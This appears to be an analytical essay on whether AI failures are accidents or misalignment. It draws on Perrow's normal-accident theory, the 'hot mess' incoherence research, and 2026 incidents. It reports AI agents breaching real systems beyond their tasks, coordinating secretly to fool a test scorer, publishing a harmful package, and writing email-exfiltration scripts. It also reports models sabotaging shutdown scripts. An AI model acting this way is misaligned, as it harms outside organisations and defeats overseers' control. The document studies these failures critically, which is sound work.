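Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding the scorer, so that the agents could fool it. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check, and by OpenAI's account the effort did not improve the agents' scores. Early accounts had suggested that the agents were after the answers. Fortune (2026) reported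 in late July that they had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's data sets and might not even have considered this cheating.

The investigators also found that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." It paused, then continued after another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of those active on the board during the attack joined in. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication arose from training in which agents learned to work together.

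The evidence about motive comes largely from the agents' messages and written reasoning, which may not fully reflect how they made their decisions. There was far too much of it for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and may have given too charitable a picture. Still, they estimate that efforts to trick the scorer made up most of the board's activity in the day and a half before the attack, so their conclusion doesn't depend on a few revealing remarks.

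OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, agents put so much traffic through the shared service that it stopped working. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. The leaders of that response didn't know about the board, and OpenAI resumed testing.

OpenAI also had software for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but hadn't applied it to these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

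### Tests that reached real companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The systems belonged to three organisations.

These models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the machines connected. The models therefore reached the internet without escaping from anything, and they took what they found there to be part of the exercise.

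Three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** was looking for a made-up company that shared its name with a real website. It broke into the real company's systems and reached several hundred rows of data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a harmful software package on a real public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Its reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the setting was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
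- **An unreleased research model** broke into a company's application, later worked out that the target was real, and stopped without being told to.

Anthropic finds it encouraging that the newest of the three models stopped, but cautions that these incidents were not a controlled comparison. It says that checking every route to the internet before the tests, and watching the logs during them, would have helped expose the problem sooner. It couldn't rely on the victims to raise the alarm, since neither of the two organisations it had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

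More cases came to light in the autumn. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have affected them, and that Google and Meta traced their own incidents to misconfigured tests. On 15 October, India's cybersecurity agency said that AI models under test had entered Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records. According to Khaleej Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026), none of the organisations had detected the intrusions, and the AI companies reported every case.

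On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a mathematics test for AI. Trajectory Labs, a research company, had asked them for the official answers to problems that didn't exist, and had repeatedly told them never to give up. AndreyEx's Russian blog post *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* says nobody had told the agents to hack anything. Trajectory Labs identified them as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this. The case supports OpenAI's view that agents become more dangerous when they have an impossible task and no acceptable way to stop.

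On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agent never ran the scripts. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training intended to make models resist malicious instructions.

People have also blamed AI for failures that had ordinary causes. After outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration in November, the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence could have caused them. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* attributes the outages to a network-capacity issue, a software bug and a router installation.

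### Were these accidents?

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) treats the Hugging Face breach as an accident. This is right about the people, since nobody at OpenAI wanted it to happen, but less clearly right about the agents, which broke into Hugging Face as a means of passing their test. A burglar who breaks a window to get into a shop does not break it by accident, even if he would have preferred an open door. The earlier failure of OpenAI's internal service is easier to call an accident, since it was apparently a side effect of heavy traffic.

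Mythos 5 was more like an actor who fires a gun after someone assures him it is loaded with blanks. He means to pull the trigger but is wrong about what will happen. Opus 4.7 is a harder case because it continued after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic says the model assumed the real system was part of the exercise.

Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by whether a system causes harm knowingly. By that standard, the Hugging Face attack was largely misalignment and the Mythos 5 case was closer to a mistake. The companies describe the incidents similarly. OpenAI concluded that its incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it admits that the line isn't sharp.

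The distinction affects what would have prevented the harm. Anthropic could probably have avoided all three incidents by disconnecting the test machines from the internet. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but they found ways around the barriers. The company is now strengthening those barriers and also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

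## When capable systems fail, is it by accident or by pursuing a wrong goal?

One way to tell a wrong goal from an accident is to give an AI system the same task many times. A system that keeps failing in the same way may be working towards something its developers didn't want. If it fails differently each time, a wrong goal is less likely.

### The hot-mess hypothesis

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He was questioning a well-known story in which a superintelligent machine, told to maximise paperclip production, overthrows governments and covers the Earth in factories. Such a machine would have to be "supercoherent" as well as clever, pursuing one goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. He pointed out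 that people, though clever, constantly undermine their own plans.

His evidence was a small survey. Volunteers with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning listed 60 organisms, people, organisations and AI models. Five people ranked the list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

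The people ranking coherence disagreed widely, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. He also suggested that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and seem less so only because we understand less of what they do. The survey shows what eleven scientists thought, which is only weak evidence about how AI systems behave.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the opinions with repeated tests. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers, and most of the work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They used a standard formula from statistics:

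error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its separate attempts scatter around that average. The researchers defined error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and 1 means all of its error comes from inconsistency.

Suppose a question has three options and A is right. We can write A as (1, 0, 0), B as (0, 1, 0) and C as (0, 0, 1), and measure error as squared distance. A model that always picks B has an average answer of (0, 1, 0). Its bias² is (0 − 1)² + (1 − 0)² = 2 and its variance is 0, so its error-incoherence is 0.

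Another model picks A four times in ten, B three times and C three times, so its average answer is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Its bias² is (0.4 − 1)² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.54. Its variance, the average squared distance of its ten answers from this average, is 0.66. Its error-incoherence is 0.66 / (0.54 + 0.66) = 0.55.

| Times it picks A (right) | B | C | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
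| 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The model in the last row is right nine times in ten and has the highest error-incoherence of the four. The score describes what kind of errors a model makes, so a model with very few errors can still score close to 1.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

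The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. The researchers gave them graduate-level science questions from the GPQA test and exam questions in 57 subjects from the MMLU test. They collected 30 answers to each question, three with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt.

The researchers also ran each model 30 times on 500 real programming problems from SWE-Bench and measured how much the software test results varied between runs. They also asked safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. On one, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example because its variance was unusually high. Their main results used a logarithmic version of the formula, and the squared version showed the same overall pattern.

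Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held across all the tasks and leading models they tested, and they call it their most robust finding.

Question difficulty could explain why longer reasoning goes with higher error-incoherence, since models reason for longer on hard questions. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence.

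A critic on the forum LessWrong offered another explanation that fits the same data. A short chain of reasoning may make only one wrong answer look plausible, while a long one can do so for several. As the table above shows, if short attempts split 4–6 between A and B, and long attempts split 4–3–3 among all three options, accuracy stays at 40% while error-incoherence rises from 0.40 to 0.55. In that case, the pattern would come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models.

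The critic's point weakens the claim that long reasoning makes a model incoherent, but the two are still correlated. Someone who relies on a model for long tasks can still expect its failures to vary from one attempt to the next. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) similarly suggests that repeated runs of an agent that operates a computer can fail because the agent follows a different plan each time, even when its instructions are clear.

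Averaging several attempts made errors more consistent. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini for every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same, as expected mathematically. If we average five attempts by the model that splits 4–3–3, its variance falls from 0.66 to about 0.13 and its error-incoherence from 0.55 to about 0.20. Its bias² stays at 0.54, so averaging doesn't help with errors that a model makes consistently.

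Giving models a larger reasoning budget also lowered error-incoherence slightly, except in Sonnet 4. Error-incoherence rose by much more than this when a model happened to reason for longer than usual.

### Do larger models fail less consistently?

The evidence on model size is much weaker. The researchers sorted MMLU questions by how long a large Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared models of different sizes within three open families. On easy questions, larger models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest group of questions, error-incoherence rose with size for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3.

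In another experiment, they trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right target before learning to pursue it reliably.

The paper's original summary emphasised the settings in which larger models were more incoherent. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that error-incoherence stayed level or fell with model size in most experiments, and that some of the apparent rises looked like noise. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed with this count, but the researchers' revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

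A later analysis raises a more serious problem. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, worked out that on the multiple-choice questions behind the size results, the logarithmic score is roughly:

answers that differ from the model's most common answer / answers that are wrong

If a model is right eight times out of nine, both numbers are 1 and its score is 1. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine, its score is 1/8.

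This can make a model look more incoherent when it is becoming steadier. Imagine a small model that answers ten questions ten times each. It always gives the same wrong answer to four of them, and on each of the other six it is right eight times and wrong twice. It gives 52 wrong answers, 12 of them stray, for a score of 0.23. A larger model is right nine times out of ten on every question. It gives only 10 wrong answers, but all of them are stray, so its score is 1, even though it changes its answer less often and makes far fewer mistakes.

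Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree and how often a model gets wrong a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family. Larger models were therefore more consistent in the ordinary sense, but their remaining errors may have been less systematic, which is all the original score was designed to measure.

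The finding about long reasoning doesn't have the same weakness. This score rose on the questions models reasoned about for longest, even though they were less accurate on those questions and lower accuracy would normally reduce the score.

### From test errors to goals

Hägele and colleagues take their results as some evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the plant melt down.

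A very capable system with a wrong goal should usually go wrong in the same direction, because it can work out what serves that goal. This sort of failure would show up as bias. For example, researchers trained a program to reach a coin in a game, and it learned to run to the right instead. If powerful systems mostly fail through variance, meaning that their errors are inconsistent, that suggests they have learned what people want but carry it out unreliably.

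RobertM thinks the experiments can't support a conclusion about goals. He objects partly to the word "incoherence", which most readers would take to mean muddled or self-defeating behaviour. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias term of 0.000001 would have an incoherence score of about 0.999, but it would hardly ever make a mistake, and its score would be no reason to think it couldn't carry out a plan. A member of the research team replied that the word had caused a lot of confusion and that something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The team has since changed the term to "error-incoherence".

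He also argues that getting a question wrong is different from pursuing a wrong goal. A small network that can't follow the path to the lowest point fails for lack of ability, so its errors don't show what a more able system would aim for. I think he is right, and the point also applies to the exam questions. A model that picks the wrong answer about chemistry 30 times in a row is probably mistaken about chemistry rather than pursuing a wrong goal.

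RobertM's third objection is that the paper assumes away deceptive systems, which would behave well until they had a chance to act on some other goal. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a system fits the definition of bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome that people didn't want. The definition does cover such a system, but the experiments could have detected its bias only if the system had shown it while being tested.

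The tests also left out badly chosen rewards. The researchers believe their tasks had no serious problem of this kind, because a multiple-choice question has a definite right answer. They expect bias from such rewards to matter more as models become better at whatever they are trained to do, so they recommend more work on reward hacking.

Some of the incidents of 2026 fit this warning better than the story about French poetry. Most of the agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, and Claude Opus 4.7 kept going in all four of its runs against a real company. Neither case is a proper repeated test, because the Hugging Face agents were influencing one another and four runs are too few. Still, the agents kept at a task for a long time, and many of them failed in the same direction.

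### Repeated questions to newer models

Graham and colleagues also tested more recent systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They argue that a model can vary its answers without being incoherent, because the question may be ambiguous or the model may have no preference. In earlier experiments, for example, models sabotaged a script meant to shut them down before they finished their work. Most of this resistance disappeared when other researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

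They therefore wrote 175 short questions that should leave little room for either excuse. One asks whether it's fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question to a model 20 times, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If pₖ is the share of answers in position k, the spread is:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of positions. An even split between two positions gives 2, and complete agreement gives 1.

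The 16 commercial models averaged 1.06. All 20 answers agreed on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. But the questions were short, the models had no tools, and most of those that can reason at length had that feature turned off. The results show that newer models rarely contradict themselves on clear questions, but not how consistently those models fail on a task that takes hours.

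The same study casts doubt on some of the evidence for wrong goals. Researchers often study misalignment by training a model further on a narrow set of bad examples and treating it as a stand-in for a dangerous AI. One such model, trained to write insecure code, took an average of about 2.4 different positions on each question. Asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Another model, trained on facts that match Hitler's biography, was known for claiming to be Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who it was.

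A model like that can still do harm, but it's difficult to say what goal it has. Some of these models had also become worse at arithmetic, so damage from the extra training may explain part of their inconsistency.

### Is inconsistent failure safer?

Sohl-Dickstein argued that incoherence is at least unlikely to surprise people. A system with a subtly wrong goal might seem cooperative until it acted against them, whereas an incoherent one would be visibly unreliable throughout its development. An incoherent system is also unlikely to keep working against the people trying to fix it.

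This is reassuring about frequent failures, but less so about rare ones. If a model always makes the same mistake, testers will see it the first time they try a case that triggers it, but they can easily miss a mistake it makes only occasionally.

Inconsistent errors are easier to catch by comparing several attempts, provided that the comparison happens before anything irreversible. A person can compare five drafts of a contract before using one, but comparing attempts won't restore a database after an agent has deleted the only copy. Longer tasks increase the risk. If an agent has a 1% chance of a serious error at each step, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

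An incoherent system can still be effective. Sohl-Dickstein describes a system's effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By this measure, a system with ten times the capability of a perfectly coherent one is still five times as effective if it applies only half of that capability coherently.

Another LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, goes further and calls incoherence the most pressing safety problem with current agents. Its author thinks the word covers three different faults. For example, suppose an agent deletes a customer database that it was told at the start of a long job to leave alone. It may have lost track of the instruction, failed to check whether the database was in use, or taken both into account and deleted the data anyway.

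The post proposes a test for which fault is responsible. Researchers could repeat the warning just before the decision and, separately, give the agent an easy way to ask for more information. If either change stops the harm, bad values were probably not the cause. The author expects these two changes to prevent most failures but offers no data, so this is a guess, though one that would be fairly easy to test.

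## Are accidents inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems?

In March 1979, more than half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory around this accident. His encyclopedia entry on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, attributes the accident to four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures by itself. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

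Perrow concluded that some systems will eventually have accidents like this no matter how careful their operators are. He called these normal accidents because they follow from a system's design, not because they are common.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow's theory depends on two properties. Interactive complexity means that a system's parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan or foresee. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one process to warm another, so trouble in the first can upset the second. Tight coupling means that one event quickly forces the next, leaving little slack for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or withdraw a bad decision.

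Perrow combines the two properties in a grid:

| | Linear (few unexpected interactions) | Complex (many unexpected interactions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

If a dam breaks, people may not have time to stop the flood, but engineers can understand the failure. In a nuclear plant, operators may lack both the time and the understanding to stop an accident. Perrow thought some complex, tightly coupled systems could do so much damage that societies should abandon them, scale them back or redesign them.

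The number of possible interactions in a system grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so one with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs. It also has 161,700 groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, but engineers can't test them all.

Suppose each of the 100 parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a small failure on any given day, and the failures are independent. Two particular parts will both fail on the same day about once in 100 million days. But 100 parts form 4,950 pairs, so some pair will fail on the same day about once in 20,000 days, or 55 years. One plant might never have a double failure in its working life, but a country with a thousand such plants would have one about every three weeks.

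If managers cut maintenance and each part became ten times as likely to fail, double failures would become a hundred times as frequent, or about one every 200 days at a single plant. This is why Perrow worried about pressure to produce more, which makes small failures more common and gives them more chances to interact.

A safeguard is itself a part, so adding one to a system of 100 parts creates 100 new pairs of parts that could interact. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature at the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) find Perrow's argument about such safeguards compelling but reject his conclusion that accidents are inevitable.

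Ordinary failures also add up without any interaction. If a program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day and 1,000 organisations run it independently, the chance of at least one failure that day is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Over 30 days it is about 95%. A failure somewhere is then almost certain, but it may be trivial. (If all the organisations rely on one model, their failures may not be independent, and many could happen at once.)

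More has to go wrong for an accident to become a catastrophe. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed at least 4,000 people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was as deadly, because other conditions were missing, such as a wind blowing towards a crowded neighbourhood. Perrow also stresses that most accidents are preventable failures of single components. He says people could clearly have avoided Bhopal, the Chernobyl reactor explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

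### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, later described in a joint report how trading programs had driven the fall.

Investors were already nervous when an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume without bringing in many new buyers, so the firm's program sold faster as the price fell. The futures exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and futures prices began to recover soon afterwards. But many firms' programs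 had stopped trading individual shares because prices were moving so strangely. With few buyers left, some shares briefly sold for a penny while futures were recovering.

This could happen even with every program working as intended. Two booksellers' pricing programs also worked as intended when they drove the price of a biology book past $1.7 million, but nobody had to buy the book, and people had weeks to notice the price. In the futures market, each sale changed the conditions for the next one within a fraction of a second. The five-second pause helped because it restored some slack to the system.

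The crash also involved deliberate manipulation. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating the futures market with large orders that he meant to cancel, and prosecutors said he had done this on the day of the crash. Economists disagree about how much his orders contributed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Organisations can also become less safe through a series of small decisions. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people come to accept a departure from safety standards because nothing terrible has happened yet. Her main case was the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but every safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers warned that the seals might fail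 in the cold. Managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the same idea to the Boeing 737 MAX. To compete with the Airbus A320neo, Boeing modified the old 737 instead of designing a new plane. This was faster and cheaper, and it spared airlines expensive simulator training. The larger new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down.

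MCAS was originally meant only for rare situations in which the plane's nose pointed steeply upward. Boeing later gave it more power over the aircraft and let it rely on one sensor. Each change was assessed and judged acceptable. In 2018 and 2019, MCAS responded to faulty sensor data by repeatedly pushing down the noses of two planes. The pilots couldn't override it, and both planes crashed.

The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, might have caught the problem, but Boeing employees did much of the certification work on its behalf. A congressional investigation found that the agency's managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Boeing also argued that the software's success in a military tanker was enough to show it was safe. The version in the 737 MAX had important differences, and pilots were not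 told about them.

These crashes are good evidence that organisations can drift into danger while following their procedures, but weaker evidence for Perrow's theory. A single faulty sensor was enough to set off MCAS, and a second sensor could have exposed the fault, so this looks more like a preventable component failure than an unforeseeable interaction.

Kroll and colleagues argue that in disasters more generally, people usually knew about the hazards beforehand but didn't act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. Perrow agrees about several of their examples, including Bhopal, so they disagree less than it first appears. He also gives a reason to be careful with hindsight. American safety inspectors declared a chemical plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it had a leak, then returned afterward and called it an accident waiting to happen.

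### Normal accidents and AI

*Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* (Maas, 2018) is an early application of Perrow's theory to AI. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argues that AI systems are opaque and often act faster than people can intervene, particularly in financial markets, cyberspace and war. Software that monitors an AI system or shuts it down can itself fail, and may encourage operators to take more risks. Opacity also makes it harder to learn from near misses, since people may not know what one looks like.

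Maas allows for exceptions. A biased program that advises judges on sentencing can do serious harm, but the courts act on its advice slowly enough for people to look for errors. In transport or healthcare, everyone involved may also want safe systems and have reason to share what they learn. He worries most about military rivals whose systems might escalate a conflict before anyone understands what is happening. His evidence comes mainly from older technologies, and he calls his proposed remedies "largely speculative".

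In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) make the stronger prediction that a normal accident involving AI is "only a matter of time". They expect different algorithms to interact directly as AI spreads. Their essay extends Perrow's argument but doesn't estimate when such an accident will happen, which makes the prediction hard to prove wrong.

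In December 2025, three researchers at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, looked more closely at what the interactions might be. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes two scenarios, one about an electricity network and the other about social welfare. In the electricity scenario, AI agents that trade power may all follow the same signals and make prices swing wildly, or learn to keep prices high without any explicit agreement. In the welfare scenario, agents that exchange information about people may end up scoring them even though nobody asked for a scoring system. Engineers can use these scenarios to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how likely these outcomes are.

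Barkett and colleagues shift attention from the systems to the companies that build them. They identify four conditions that let organisations drift towards disaster:

- **Production pressure** makes people who urge caution prove that something is unsafe. AI companies face this pressure from competitors and from rivalry between the United States and China.
- **False assurance from past success** leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as proof of safety. AI companies may do this when a model passes its tests and its release goes smoothly.
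- **Structural secrecy** means that the division of labour keeps information from the people who need it. OpenAI's agents are a plausible example, since one team saw them using a message board in May but the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know about it.
- **Erosion of independent oversight** happens when regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate. Many AI companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies.

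Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison has limits. Safety researchers have resigned from AI companies and the companies have revised their safety policies. These facts are consistent with drift but do not prove it, since both could also happen at organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. AI companies are also more aware of their own risks than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage. The three historical cases all ended in disaster, so they show how drift works but not how often it leads to disaster. Perrow noticed the same gap in accident investigations, where investigators blame the conditions at the plant that failed without checking how many other plants had those conditions and no accident.

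Barkett and colleagues propose a way to distinguish drift from learning. Changes to a company's safety policies should follow new information about safety if the company is learning, and competitors' moves if it is drifting. Researchers could check this with policies that are already public, although a company may well get new safety information and a new competitor in the same month, which would make it hard to tell which one led to a change.

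### Organisations with few accidents

Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids are hazardous, yet researchers have found teams that run them with few serious accidents. High-reliability theory is an attempt to explain how. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the usual traits of such organisations, including constant training, careful procedures, backup systems and a culture in which people watch for trouble.

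Perrow doubted that an organisation could run a system that is both tightly coupled and complex with centralised and decentralised control at once, though such a system needs both. Tight coupling requires quick orders from the top, because only people there can see the whole system, but complexity requires decisions from the people closest to the equipment, because only they can make sense of a strange fault. High-reliability researchers reply that an organisation can do both if leaders set common goals and train everyone in them but leave individual decisions to the people on the spot.

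In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argues that people and AI together must meet this standard wherever a mistake could be catastrophic. This is a sensible aim, but it is unclear how far the evidence carries over. Dulac and colleagues point out that the organisations in the original studies didn't really have Perrow's two properties. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep planes far apart, which gives them time to correct errors. The aircraft carriers were operating in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather.

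Researchers who study high-reliability organisations described them as having "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". An AI company could still train its staff and investigate near misses, but its engineers can't claim to understand its models that well.

Perrow reports that the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces, and found high-reliability theory inadequate. This evidence comes from only one system, though it was both complex and tightly coupled.

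Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Shrivastava and colleagues try to reconcile the two theories by taking time into account. An organisation may be highly reliable for years while its staff gradually find easier ways to work and stop following the written procedures. This does little harm while there is slack. But when an emergency forces teams to coordinate closely, they discover that other teams no longer do what the manual says. Shrivastava and colleagues also observe that an inevitable accident doesn't matter in practice if the expected wait for it is much longer than the system's life. This may be true of the plant with one double failure every 55 years.

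### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks Perrow identified the right dangers but was too pessimistic about preventing accidents. She and her colleagues argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which makes a system more complex by adding backups and extra protective devices. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material, separate parts that don't need to be connected, or shape two plugs differently so that nobody can swap them. Such changes often make the system simpler. Engineers also don't have to foresee every accident to limit the harm, since lifeboats are useful whatever makes a ship sink.

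Leveson distinguishes safety from reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but reliable parts can still cause harm when they interact, as the trading programs did in the Flash Crash. She treats safety as a control problem. Engineers decide which states a system must never enter, then make sure someone or something can keep the system out of those states.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's approach to AI. A controller, whether a person or a program, needs four things: a goal that includes the safety limits, the power to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an accurate model of the process. A household thermostat needs a target temperature, a switch for the boiler, a thermometer, and a rule that the room warms up when the boiler is on. If any of these is missing or wrong, the room may overheat even though the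 boiler works perfectly.

Dobbe uses the four conditions to analyse a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare-benefit fraud. A risk-scoring system influenced whom the authorities investigated. According to Dobbe, the system used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards and did not account for what a false accusation would do to a family. Some families lost their homes. A more accurate score would have helped some of the families, but the others would still have needed a quick way to challenge the decision.

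Leveson's approach gives engineers more to act on than Perrow's, and hazard analysis turns it into a practical method. The hardest condition to meet for AI is having an accurate model of the system, because nobody can fully predict what a large neural network will do. Engineers can get around part of this problem by limiting what the network can affect. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, whatever the network outputs. But people often want agents because they can act in many systems at once, so these limits can also make agents less useful.

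### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to contain AI accidents much as they have contained accidents in other industries. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that companies adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and that unreliable products lose money. Regulators can deal with problems that market pressure doesn't prevent. After the Flash Crash, for example, they introduced curbs such as circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically when prices move too far.

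Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose car killed a person in 2018, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause these differences in success, which is plausible, but they compare only a handful of companies. They also give social media as a counterexample. Social media companies had little incentive to make their recommendation algorithms safer, partly because it is hard to prove that an algorithm caused a particular harm.

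Their optimism does not extend to military AI, where Maas saw the greatest danger. They also accept that one company could control so many devices that a single failure would be catastrophic, and that the company's later bankruptcy would not make up for the harm.

Some evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view less well. They cite the Epic Sepsis Model as an example of why complex models spread slowly in medicine. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the sepsis. Yet hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone had evaluated it independently. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect risks to arise mainly when people deploy AI, not while companies develop it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

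Still, the damage from these incidents was limited, and companies and regulators have responded to several of them. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict roughly this outcome. Perrow would expect it too, because this type of accident seldom turns into a catastrophe, so a few contained incidents don't show which view is right.

### Can anyone test Perrow's theory?

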